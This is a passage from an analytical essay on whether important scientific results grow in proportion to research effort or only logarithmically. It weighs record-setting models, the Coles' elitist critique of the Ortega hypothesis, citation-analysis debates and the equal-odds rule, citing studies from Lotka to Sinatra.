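The model also bears on the number of first-rate results, because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and doubling the draws brings 0.69 new records on average (the natural logarithm of 2), however many draws came before. A thousand ingredients should yield about 690 records, and 2,000 about 1,390. Records therefore grow in proportion to the number of papers if each paper adds an ingredient, which opens up many new recipes, but only as the logarithm of that number if each paper tries a single recipe.

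But nobody can test that many recipes, because three hundred ingredients make more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that researchers can reject most combinations at a glance. He recalls the economist George Akerlof's remark that most are probably like chicken ice cream, and compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who find good moves without examining every line of play. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that much of the progress comes from researchers' judgement in ruling out bad combinations before anyone tries them. If that judgement does not keep improving as the combinations multiply, researchers' time will limit how many recipes they examine, and the logarithmic relationship will return. Martin Weitzman, the economist whose work Jones builds on, thought that our capacity to process ideas limited growth in this way.

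Jones's evidence also has a gap. He cites growth in journal articles, at 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, alongside growth in patents as a sign that valuable new ideas are multiplying. But an article does not have to beat everything published before it, so the growth in articles could equally be growth in the number of draws. The breakthrough patents are better evidence because that count is designed to pick out important work.

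### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt derives a logarithm without using records. He considers a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty we do not know even to the nearest power of ten. He suggests assuming that the effort required is equally likely to fall within each doubling across some plausible range. If the range runs from 10 to 10,000 person-years, each doubling of total effort has about a 10% chance of solving the problem, as judged before work starts.

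That describes our expectations, since a single problem is either solved or not. For a whole field, he makes the stronger claim that actual returns will follow a logarithm over a reasonable range. He assumes that the field has many separate problems, with difficulties spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude. He also assumes that a problem's difficulty has little to do with the benefit of solving it, and that no single solution is worth vastly more than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort then adds roughly the same benefit.

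Researchers rarely know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers what happens if they work on all of them equally. One of his examples has 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the last. The figures for working in parallel are his, and those for solving the easiest first follow from the same assumptions.

| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel |
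|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 yields 14 more solutions when researchers take the easiest problems first, as expected with logarithmic returns, but 23 more when they work on problems in parallel. The parallel method catches up because effort already spent on unsolved problems still counts, and later effort is divided among fewer problems. Cotton-Barratt regards this catching up as mostly an artefact, because the number of open questions in real fields tends to grow as people work on them. But if some of the new questions are easy, they can also make a field's returns better than logarithmic.

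The argument depends mostly on the assumption that difficulties are spread evenly. If each order of magnitude of difficulty held ten times as many problems as the one below, the number solved would grow as the square root of effort. If a problem's value were proportional to its difficulty, benefits would rise in proportion to effort. An even spread is a sensible guess only for someone who knows nothing about the field. For example, doubling spending on a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million barely raises the chance of vaccinating the world, because manufacturing and delivery alone cost billions.

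*Part 4* of the series (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) takes its evidence from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Experience curves fit only loosely, because they show the cost of a product falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, which is a power law. It becomes a logarithm only if we measure progress by the percentage saved. Quality of life is even further from a count of discoveries.

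Drug approvals are more relevant. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Under logarithmic returns, the yield of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to cumulative spending, so a hundredfold fall implies that cumulative spending rose a hundredfold. Under square-root returns, the same fall would require a ten-thousandfold rise. The decline stopped around 2010 and approvals per dollar have recovered slightly, but the newer drugs have fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

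These figures measure the effort needed per success, and Cotton-Barratt's law also describes how that effort rises. If researchers publish one paper for each problem they solve, and hard problems are no more or less important than easy ones, the share of first-rate papers stays the same. The share falls only if the number of papers grows in proportion to effort, for example because a hard problem takes a hundred papers to solve and an easy one takes one.

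### Fixed and moving standards

Under the simple model of independent draws, whether returns are logarithmic depends on what counts as "first-rate". If each draw has the same chance of passing a fixed standard, first-rate results grow in proportion to the number of draws. This is the reasoning behind the equal-odds rule, the claim that each of a scientist's papers has the same chance of being a hit. If a first-rate result must instead beat everything before it, the standard rises with each new record, and the number of first-rate results grows as the logarithm of the number of draws.

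In a city with a stable climate, the total number of days above 35°C rises in proportion to the number of years on record. New all-time highs become ever rarer over the same years, even though hot days are as likely as before.

Some moving standards do not give a logarithm. Suppose a result is first-rate if it ranks among the best k so far when it appears. The nth result then has a k/n chance of qualifying, and the growth of the total depends on whether k grows with the literature.

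| Test for a first-rate result | Chance for the nth draw | Total after 1 million draws | Total after 10 million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a bar that one draw in 10,000 clears | 1/10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Best so far | 1/n | 14 | 17 |
| Among the 100 best so far | 100/n | about 1,020 | about 1,250 |
| Among the √n best so far | 1/√n | about 2,000 | about 6,300 |
| In the top 1% so far | 1/100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

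A textbook that always covers 100 discoveries would show logarithmic returns. If the number it covered grew as the square root of the literature, it would show square-root returns. A citation study that takes the top 1% of papers must find proportional returns. The same set of draws could produce all three curves, depending only on the length of the list.

A fixed standard suits a patient who needs a cure, since an effective drug is just as useful if a better one for another disease already exists. A moving standard suits someone who wants to know the best theory of gravity, because a worse theory adds little once a better one is available. With a fixed standard, however, we have to count each discovery only once, because a second team that finds penicillin meets the standard without adding to what we know. Proportional returns therefore require a large supply of different first-rate results,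 but the fields Cotton-Barratt describes run short of easy ones.

### Learning from earlier draws

Papers often resemble each other, which breaks the assumption of independence. This alone has little effect on the logarithmic growth in records. If papers come in batches of ten near-copies, a million papers amount to 100,000 draws and produce about 12 records instead of the 14 expected from independent papers, but each tenfold increase in papers still adds 2.3 records. Jones likewise expects his results to hold for correlated draws, provided the correlation fades quickly.

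Learning undermines the logarithm more, because later researchers start from what earlier ones found. A simple model of this is a random walk, in which each result equals the last one plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down. The expected number of records is then about 1.13 × √n, or roughly 1,130 in a million steps. After a record, the next step has an even chance of setting another, as *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) notes. If researchers instead discard failures and always start from the best result so far, records grow in proportion to attempts, as long as each attempt has the same chance of improving on that result. Under the same moving standard, independent draws give only logarithmic growth.

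When people learn between attempts, they can set far more records than the logarithm predicts. In speedrunning, players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, and they practise and copy each other's routes and tricks. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, an average of 69 each. It would take about three billion trillion independent draws to produce even 50 records on average. The sample includes only categories with at least 50 records, but if attempts were independent draws, there would not be 25 such categories to select.

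Later records also brought smaller improvements. On Erdil and Sevilla's fitted curve, the percentage cut in time from the hundredth record in a category is about a twentieth of the cut from the tenth. A few categories suddenly began to improve faster after a slow period. Learning can therefore produce far more records than expected from the logarithm while the gain from each one shrinks, and counting records alone would not reveal the slowdown.

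In science, a discovery can also improve the draws that come after it. Sornette and Zajdenweber give the example of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Few physicists expected anyone to beat the temperature record when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at 33 degrees above absolute zero. Others then searched related materials, which earlier researchers had not known to try, and found dozens more superconductors, eventually reaching 135 degrees. Kortum left such effects out to keep his model simple, but said that a fuller version could let each success shift the distribution of undiscovered ideas. If better instruments, training or AI keep raising that distribution fast enough, records will grow faster than logarithmically.

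## The elitist position: the Cole brothers against the Ortega hypothesis

The simplest model of records assumes that every paper is drawn from the same distribution of quality, whoever wrote it. But sociologists who counted the work of individual scientists found very large differences between scientists. If a few people write nearly everything that later scientists use, output could double with little effect on progress, because most of the extra papers would come from everyone else.

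### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many contributions individual chemists and physicists had made. The number of authors with n publications fell roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one publication, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. For physics he used Felix Auerbach's 1910 chronology of discoveries. Auerbach included only physicists he considered important, as the science policy blog Nintil points out, so the inequality exists even among notable contributors.

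If no author writes more than 1,000 papers, Lotka's law implies that 61% of authors publish only once, while the 6% with ten or more papers write 62% of the literature.

Price's square-root law is more extreme. It holds that half the papers come from a group of authors whose number is the square root of the total. This follows from Lotka's law only if the most productive author's output grows in proportion to the size of the field. That person would have about 60 papers in a field of 100 authors, which is possible, but about 600,000 in a field of a million. If no one can write more than 1,000 papers, the top 1,000 of a million authors produce about 13% of the papers rather than half.

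Modern data also contradict Price's law. Nintil cites a 2014 count by John Ioannidis and colleagues, who found that about 15 million people published something between 1996 and 2011. The square root of 15 million is about 3,900. Even if journals published only a million papers a year, those 3,900 people would have needed to write more than 2,000 papers each to produce half of them, or more than two a week for 16 years.

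Ioannidis and colleagues found a core of about 150,000 people, or 1% of the total, who published in every one of the 16 years. Their names were on 40% of all papers and 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. These figures exaggerate how much of the work they did, since a paper counts as theirs if any of its authors belongs to the core. The head of a laboratory may sign every paper from the group, while the students who did the experiments publish once or twice and leave.

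Modest differences in ability can produce large differences in output. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that publication counts at the Los Alamos and Brookhaven laboratories followed a lognormal distribution, which arises when many factors multiply. He suggested that writing a paper takes several abilities in succession, such as choosing a good problem, solving it and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight steps will produce about 26 times as much.

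### What Ortega wrote

The Ortega hypothesis holds that average scientists make small discoveries, without which the great ones would be impossible. The Coles, who opposed this view, named it after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. In *The Revolt of the Masses*, Ortega wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". Jonathan Cole quoted the passage in his 1969 dissertation and interpreted it as stating the hypothesis. Writers on the subject call the opposing view the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. It holds that important work rests mainly on earlier important work by a few people.

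Hoerman and Nowicke compared the quotation with the book in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (1995) and found that Cole had left out several sentences without marking the gap. Ortega explained in those sentences that much of physics and biology is mechanical work that almost anyone can do, using established methods as one uses a machine. He thought that specialization had made every modern scientist a "learned ignoramus", so he did not divide scientists into an elite and the rest, and he wanted a cultivated minority to lead society. Hoerman and Nowicke conclude that his view was closer to the Coles' own than to the hypothesis they named after him.

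They are right that the hypothesis is mostly the Coles' own. Ortega wrote that most scientists help science advance, but he did not claim that great discoveries build on many small ones. The missing sentences even support an argument the Coles later used, that scientists who do routine research are easy to replace because almost anyone can do it.

The hypothesis has had real supporters, however. The Coles attributed it to both Ortega and Howard Florey, who helped develop penicillin. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index from which the Coles took their data, said he subscribed to it.

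### The 1972 study of physicists

Jonathan and Stephen Cole published *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) in *Science*. They found the most cited paper by each of 84 university physicists and looked up the people whose work it cited. If all physicists contributed equally to important work, any group of physicists would have a share of these citations close to its share of the profession.

The first two columns of figures below come from Nintil's account of the results, and the last follows from them by arithmetic.

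| Group of physicists | Share of physicists | Share of citations | Citations per person, compared with physicists outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top nine departments | 21% | 60% | 5.6 times |
| With at least one award | 26% | 70% | 6.6 times |
| With more than 60 citations | 8% | 43% | 8.7 times |

Nintil describes the 8% as a share of papers, but it is presumably a share of physicists, since the group consists of people. This row has the largest ratio but is the weakest evidence. Heavily cited people receive a disproportionate share of citations by definition, so we would expect them to be over-represented in almost any set of papers. Departments and awards are better tests because they do not depend directly on citation counts.

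All three rows show a strong bias towards eminent physicists. But 40% of the citations went to people outside the top departments, 30% to people without awards and 57% to people who were not heavily cited. The Coles estimated that non-elite scientists produced 15 to 20% of the work that important papers cited. That estimate requires a broader definition of the elite than any in the table. If the Ortega hypothesis says only that average scientists contribute substantially, these figures hardly refute it.

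The Coles then examined papers in *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, and found that its less cited papers also drew disproportionately on the work of eminent physicists. They concluded that even minor research depends mainly on the elite.

They also found that 80% of the papers the journal published in 1963 received four citations or fewer in the 1966 Science Citation Index, and 47% received one or none. Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, reported these figures in *The Spectator*, but gave the year of publication as 1962, and told readers that many papers "are read by no one else". The figures do not show this, because people read many papers that they never cite. The 1966 index also covers only citations made that year, so a paper with four could have received dozens over its lifetime.

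Other researchers soon repeated the main test. Kretschmer and Müller (1990), in *A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis*, report that Green found the same pattern in criminology and Oromaner found it in American sociology. Snizek found a similar tendency among Dutch physicists, but thought it too weak to reject the Ortega hypothesis completely. The more experienced physicists in his sample tended to cite colleagues who were cited less, which counts against the Coles' position if eminence usually comes with experience.

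Kretschmer and Müller instead used the number of papers a scientist had published as a rough measure of eminence. In three of the four journals they studied, authors cited people with a similar number of publications more often than would be expected by chance. The fourth, a social psychology journal, showed no such pattern. These results support the Coles' claim that leading scientists build on each other's work. But they also suggest that less productive scientists build on each other's work more than we would expect if everyone depended on the same elite.

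### The argument for a smaller science

The Coles went on to ask whether physics could advance as fast with far fewer physicists. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Citations show, at least roughly, whose work scientists have used.
2. Both important and minor papers rely mainly on work by a small elite.
3. Others could easily replace the lesser scientists whose work the elite does use.
4. Science does not need these lesser scientists for other purposes, such as training the next elite.
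5. Universities can recognize future members of the elite, who would still choose science if it were smaller.

The Coles used their third premise to answer the objection that even great papers cite some ordinary work. They conceded that someone would eventually duplicate any discovery, but argued that some scientists have many more "functional equivalents" than others. Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed the existence of quarks, would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. They compared lesser scientists to laboratory technicians, who do necessary work but are not individually essential.

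Nintil illustrates the point with three leading researchers who cite 30 papers by 100 lesser scientists. The 70 scientists whom nobody cites could leave without any loss, but no one knows in advance who they will be. If 70 left at random, only nine of the 30 useful ones would remain on average, and those left would have to do the missing work.

Whether a scientist can be replaced also depends on how many colleagues could take over. Suppose a discovery needs a minor result that ten people could supply, each with a 30% chance of doing so in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and it is still 96% if one of them leaves. With only five people, it drops to 83%. If the discovery needs ten such results, halving every group reduces the chance of having them all from 75% to 16%. The Coles may be right that science can do without any particular average scientist, but losing half of them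 could still make some discoveries much less likely.

To support the fourth premise, the Cole brothers noted that 69% of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences and 80% of American Nobel laureates had earned their doctorates at only nine universities. This suggests that the elite mostly trains its own successors. But a fifth of the laureates earned their doctorates at other universities. If those doctoral programmes had closed, science would have lost these people unless the nine had admitted them.

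The Coles were least sure of the fifth premise. They believed that departments could identify promising applicants, but worried that some very able people would choose other careers if science shrank. They hoped that better job prospects and more resources for each scientist would prevent this. In physics, their tentative proposal would have roughly halved the number of new doctorates. It would avoid harming science only if every future leader ranked in the better half of the applicants.

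### Influences that authors do not cite

The first premise attracted the most criticism. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, both biologists, examined how much of the influence on a paper appears in its bibliography, and reported in *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) that "very little does". According to Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, they read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and worked out which earlier studies each had drawn on. Covering these influences would have taken at least 719 references, but the papers contained 216, or 30% of that number. One paper had no references at all, and the most complete covered 64% of its influences. Kretschmer and Müller quote a lower estimate of 15% from the same pair.

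In 1972 the Coles had already argued that authors who leave out an important predecessor usually do so through oversight, and that we can treat omitted citations to less influential work as random. If all omissions were random, every group would lose the same proportion of its citations and keep the same share, even with a coverage of 30%.

The result changes a great deal if omissions are not random. The top nine departments received 60% of the citations in the Coles' sample. The table shows what their true share of influence would be under two assumptions about what authors leave out.

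| Influences from the top departments that authors cite | Influences from elsewhere that authors cite | Overall coverage | True share of the top departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 31% | 38% |
| 25% | 50% | 31% | 75% |

Both cases are consistent with the coverage the MacRobertses found, so that figure alone does not show whether the Coles overstated or understated the elite's influence.

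Citation counts may overstate or understate the influence of the elite. An author may learn about ten little-known studies from one well-known paper and cite only that paper, which would inflate the elite's apparent influence. But scientists often stop citing a famous result once everyone knows it. Nintil gives the example of PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA, which biologists constantly mention without citing the original paper. According to the blog, counting these missing citations would probably make the distribution more unequal, but this is an assumption.

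Cole and Cole (1987) answered the MacRobertses with *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, in a special issue of *Scientometrics* on the dispute. Other contributors defended citation counts on statistical grounds. Nicolaisen quotes Henry Small, who agreed that no single reference list records every influence but thought that large numbers of lists could still indicate influence. Nederhof and van Raan argued that valid patterns would emerge from a large enough sample even if authors chose many of their references arbitrarily.

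A large sample removes random errors, but it does not remove a bias that most authors share. The two sides were still arguing about this ten years later. Garfield (1997), in *Validation of Citation Analysis*, objected that the MacRobertses were demanding too much, because a paper needs to cite only the relevant work that led up to it, not every historical influence. MacRoberts (1997), under the same title, replied that citing is biased and that the bias is not random. Garfield's point defends citation indexes well as a guide to current research, but it helps the Coles less, because they wanted to know which scientists progress depends on, including those whose work has become background knowledge.

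Critics also suspected that authors cite famous people to make their own papers more convincing. The evidence in Nicolaisen's review is mostly against this. White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly favour the less famous. Moed and Garfield found that authoritative works make up a smaller share of shorter reference lists, so authors who have to be selective do not keep the famous names and drop the rest.

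These findings make citations more trustworthy, but they fit the Coles' conclusion poorly. If authors cite honestly and cite scientists at all levels, average scientists presumably do some of the work that others need.

Not every citation reflects real use, either. Moravcsik and Murugesan classified 706 references in 30 theoretical papers from *Physical Review* and judged 41% of them perfunctory. Chubin and Moitra studied 43 physics papers using their own categories and judged 20% of the references inessential. Such references would distort the Coles' results only if they went to eminent physicists more or less often than essential ones did, and the total count does not show whether they did.

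### Chance and reputation

Turner and Chubin (1976), in *Another Appraisal of Ortega, the Coles, and Science Policy*, proposed the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, named after the biblical verse that says the race is not to the swift, because time and chance happen to everyone. On this view, scientists differ only slightly in talent, and luck largely decides who becomes eminent. Eminence then attracts further recognition, a process that the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect.

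A simple model shows how much inequality this process can create between equally good scientists. Two scientists start with one citation each, and every new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to that person's current share. By the time they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so in about half of cases one scientist has at least three quarters of the citations.

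Authors strengthen the effect when they copy references from one another, since they can copy only what someone has already cited. For example, Hoerman and Nowicke found seven articles that repeated the Ortega quotation, six of them with all three of Cole's copying errors. Nicolaisen mentions a study by Simkin and Roychowdhury in which almost 80% of misprints in citations were repetitions.

The Coles had some evidence that reputation did not cause high citation counts. Physicists who won the Nobel Prize between 1955 and 1965 averaged 58 citations in the 1961 index, compared with 5.5 for other scientists. The prize does not explain the difference, because recent winners averaged 42 citations while those who had yet to win averaged 62. But many of the future winners were presumably already well known by 1961, so early luck could still have made them prominent.

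Later studies that Nintil reviews also find that honours have small effects. Azoulay and colleagues (2013) studied biomedical researchers appointed as Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, a prestigious and generously funded position. They compared papers the researchers had written before the appointment with similar papers by other scientists. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about three citations, an advantage that shrank to one after ten years, and older papers gained none. Li and colleagues (2020) found that scientists' citations per paper fell by about 11% after they won a Nobel Prize, then recovered.

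Li and colleagues also found that future laureates published hit papers early in their careers at more than six times the rate of a comparison group. They defined a hit as a paper in the top 1% by citations for its field and year. Repeated success on this scale would be very unlikely if each paper's success were an independent matter of luck. It could reflect ability, but also a good laboratory or a fortunate start that brought better students and equipment.

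The evidence therefore counts against the idea that scientists become eminent mostly because recognition brings more recognition. It does not rule out that luck decides which of several similarly able people joins the elite, because these studies begin with scientists who were already successful or later became so. If people outside the elite do equally good work that others overlook, shrinking science by cutting their jobs, as proposed, would lose many more good results than citation counts suggest.

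### Do highly cited papers rely on highly cited papers?

If great and minor papers cite the elite equally often, relying on the elite does not explain what makes a paper great, although the Coles thought minor papers' reliance on it helped their case. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) therefore compared highly cited papers with medium-cited ones. They reasoned that under the Newton hypothesis, highly cited papers should cite earlier highly cited papers more often than medium-cited papers do. Under the Ortega hypothesis, both groups should cite medium-impact work equally often, and under the Ecclesiastes hypothesis there should be no systematic connection.

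They used papers published in 2003 in journals that two major databases both covered, and traced references to papers published since 1996. They sorted each paper into one of six classes by its citations over the five years after publication, with the top 1% as the highest class.

| Field | Papers from 2003 | References traced | References to journals in the database | References going to the top 1% of papers |
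|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3.8 million | 43% | Over 20% |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2.4 million | 31% | Over 20% |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3.3 million | 31% | Under 20% |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | 0.3 million | 3% | Under 10% |

The last column covers all the papers in a field and shows again that highly cited papers receive many citations. The new evidence is that, in all four fields, papers in the top 1% gave a larger share of their references to earlier top-1% papers than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences. By Nintil's reading of the chart, over half the references in top life sciences papers went to other top papers.

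Bornmann and colleagues suggest that social scientists either belong to more separate schools of thought or publish their best work outside journals. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the database covers only 3% of social scientists' references. The Coles made their case in physics, which belongs to a group of sciences where the pattern is comparatively weak.

Authors might also cite a well-known paper only because others do. To test this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Someone writing in 2002 or early 2003 could not have known how often these papers would eventually be cited. The results hardly changed, which is good evidence that authors were not just following citation counts.

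The check does not remove the influence of reputation, since an author can recognize a famous name or laboratory on a paper that has no citations yet. It also does not exclude self-citation, which Bornmann and colleagues list among their limitations. A large research programme may produce several highly cited papers that cite one another.

Fashionable topics could produce the pattern too. If a topic attracts thousands of researchers, its papers will receive many citations and mostly cite each other, so highly cited papers will cite highly cited papers even if none is especially good. The life sciences include both cancer genetics and plant taxonomy, so comparing papers within narrower topics would be a better test of whether great work depends on earlier great work.

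The test of the Ecclesiastes hypothesis is even weaker. If impact were pure chance, the impact of citing papers would have no connection to the impact of the papers they cite. But Turner and Chubin's hypothesis also involves eminence, and eminent groups that cite one another would produce a connection even if they had become eminent by luck.

Bornmann and colleagues conclude that funders might do best to concentrate limited money on scientists who have already published high-impact work, especially in the life and health sciences. But they acknowledge that top papers also cite a notable amount of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without it. They also note that Ortega was writing about experimental science, which depends on technical help and other support that never appears in a reference list. Their results show that the best-cited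 research is connected to other well-cited research, but not that it could have been done without less-cited work.

### Concentration and thinning

The Coles could be right about the elite whether or not first-rate results are thinning. If only the elite produces such results, thinning depends on how fast the elite grows. The table shows a profession that grows from 10,000 scientists to a million, with the same number of papers per scientist. In the first three rows, only the elite produces first-rate results, one per member per generation. In the last row, there is no elite.

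| Who produces first-rate results | First-rate results with 10,000 scientists | First-rate results with a million scientists | Change in their share of new papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elite that remains 1% of the profession | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| An elite that grows as the square root of the profession | 100 | 1,000 | Falls to a tenth |
| An elite of fixed size | 100 | 100 | Falls to a hundredth |
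| Any scientist, with equal chances that fall tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | Falls to a tenth |

The second row is Price's claim about the number of good scientists, which could be true if, for example, later recruits were less able on average. The first three rows are identical when the profession has 10,000 members, so even an accurate study of that moment could not show which row science will follow. The Coles' 84 papers and the papers from 2003 that Bornmann and colleagues used each come from a single period, so they have the same limitation.

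Elitists also disagree about whether to define the elite as a number of scientists or a percentage of them. The scientist Donald Braben, whom Nintil discusses, estimates that about 300 researchers transformed science in the twentieth century, although he thinks almost any serious researcher could do so with enough courage and luck. The physicist Lee Smolin thinks perhaps two dozen theorists are pursuing visionary approaches to the basic problems of physics. Nintil puts the elite at 1 to 5% of scientists, which would be 150,000 to 750,000 of the people Ioannidis and colleagues counted. If the elite is defined as the top 1%, it grows as fast as the profession, but if its members must match Einstein or Darwin, it may not grow at all.

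The Coles' proposal to shrink science depends on how first-rate results change with the number of scientists. If physics could lose half its members without losing any important results, those members were adding papers but no first-rate findings, and recruiting more people like them would cause thinning. Testing this requires a period when the number of recruits changed sharply. Stephen Cole studied such a period with a colleague in 1985 and then abandoned the proposal.

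## The proportional position: more researchers and papers, more important results

In the early 1960s American physics departments appointed more new assistant professors each year, and then cut back sharply. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, used this rise and fall to test whether larger intakes contain a smaller share of capable scientists. Price had said they do, because he thought the number of good scientists grew only as the square root of the total number of scientists.

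### The physics hiring boom

For each year from 1963 to 1975, Cole and Meyer counted the new assistant professors in PhD-granting departments. They worked out what share had published work that was cited at least once within three years of the appointment. According to Nintil, they looked only at *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*, the leading physics journals throughout the period. Including newer journals would have added citations and made the later recruits look better.

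The share of recruits who were capable stayed roughly constant through the boom and the cutback. If their number had grown as the square root of the intake, doubling the intake would have reduced the share by 29%. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to advance knowledge through their publications is a linear function of the number who enter science.

This reversed the conclusion Stephen Cole and his brother had drawn in 1972, when they suggested that physics could train about half as many people without slowing down. Cole and Meyer acknowledged that their data did not support the earlier conclusion, and they also rejected Price's claim.

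The result is also hard to reconcile with the Coles' belief that departments can recognize the best applicants. If they can, they should hire better people when they have fewer jobs to offer, so the share should have risen during the cutback. Perhaps, as Nintil suggests, departments could not tell the good applicants from the best. Or the shortage of jobs may have put able people off physics, as the Coles had feared would happen if science shrank.

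But a single citation is a low bar. Of the physicists who started between 1963 and 1965, 55% received at least one citation within 11 years, but only 25% received five or more for their work from any one of the four periods that Cole and Meyer examined. Suppose an intake of 100 physicists includes 55 whose work is cited and two who make major discoveries. If an intake of 200 included 110 whose work is cited but still only two who make major discoveries, Cole and Meyer would have found the same share of cited physicists, even though the share of major discoverers had halved.

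Clearing the low bar was some evidence that a recruit would clear higher ones, because recruits with cited early work were far more likely to produce high-impact work later. The study is therefore good evidence that departments had not run out of competent physicists, but much weaker evidence about first-rate results.

### The equal-odds rule

Cole and Meyer counted people, but the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made a similar claim about papers. He argued that a breakthrough is an improbable event that depends on chance, so scientists who try more often succeed more often. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write his equal-odds rule as

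H = ρT + u

where T is the number of works a scientist produces, H is the number of high-quality ones, or hits, and ρ is the average hit rate. The last term, u, is the amount by which an individual does better or worse than average. With a hit rate of 5%, scientists with 20 papers would have one hit on average and those with 100 papers would have five.

The rule requires that scientists' hit rates be uncorrelated with their output, but the rates themselves can differ. Some scientists are "mass producers", who publish many papers that few people cite, while "perfectionists" publish little, but nearly all of it has a high impact. If most prolific scientists were mass producers, the line would flatten and returns would be less than proportional.

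In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues treat the idea that everyone has the same hit rate as a separate, stricter hypothesis. Even if everyone did, luck would scatter scientists around the line. They show that if the scatter is significantly smaller than luck alone would produce, this is strong evidence against the equal-odds rule itself.

Forthmann and Dumas tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons active between 1965 and 1979. A line with the slope the rule predicts did better than one whose slope and intercept they left free. The number of papers a surgeon had written as first author correlated at 0.61 with total citations and at 0.86 with the number of those papers cited at least once. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the number of cited papers cannot exceed the number written.

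Hit rates differed widely among the 50 surgeons. An earlier ranking had placed one of them, Elsberg, among the ten most creative, but he came 42nd when Forthmann and Dumas compared citations with output. The sample was small and included only eminent surgeons, so it cannot show whether the rule holds for ordinary ones.

### Do prolific scientists write more top papers?

Sandström and van den Besselaar's *Quantity and/or Quality?* (2016) used a much larger sample, about 48,000 researchers in Sweden and the 74,000 papers they published from 2008 to 2011. It also used a stricter definition of a top paper, which had to be among roughly the most cited 3.5% in its field. The table shows the average number of top papers per researcher in four of the eight fields.

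| Papers in four years | Life and medical science | Chemistry, physics and engineering | Sociology, economics and political science | Computer science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3–4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 5–8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 9–16 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 17–32 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.81 | (in the row above) |

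Researchers with 17 to 32 papers published about 12 times as much as those with two. They also had about 12 times as many top papers in chemistry, physics and engineering, and about 18 times as many in life and medical science. In the social sciences, top papers rose faster than output up to the group with 9 to 16 papers, but researchers with 17 to 32 papers published roughly twice as much as that group and had only about 45% more top papers. Returns reached a ceiling in computer science and mathematics and in the humanities. Sandström and van den Besselaar caution that journal articles may not represent those last fields well, and that their leading researchers may write for professionals or the public, who do not cite papers.

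The correlation between output and hits fell as the threshold for a hit rose, from 0.88 for papers in the top 37% to 0.78 for the top 10% and about 0.5 for the top 1%. This is consistent with the equal-odds rule, since luck matters more when hits are rarer, but it means a scientist's output is a poor guide to whether they will write a paper in the top 1%.

Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, compared each scientist's output across years for more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, using nearly 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2006. Comparing different scientists would not show what happens when the same person writes more, because prolific scientists may simply be more able or have better laboratories. When a member published more papers than in a neighbouring year, their most cited paper of that year usually had more citations and their least cited one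 had fewer. The average did not change.

They then shuffled the citation counts among each member's papers and found almost the same pattern. The best paper of a productive year is better mainly because the year has more papers and so more chances of a highly cited one, as the equal-odds rule implies. The real best papers did slightly worse than the shuffled ones in most comparisons, so publishing more may slightly reduce quality.

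### Luck multiplied by a personal factor

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, applied the same kind of shuffling to whole careers. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years. This need not mean that creativity fades with age, because when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled each person's citation counts and left the publication dates alone, the most cited papers came at the same ages as before, so their timing depended only on when people published most.

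Under the random-impact rule, the most cited paper in a career of 50 is as likely to be the first as the 25th or the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. The rule also held in six other disciplines.

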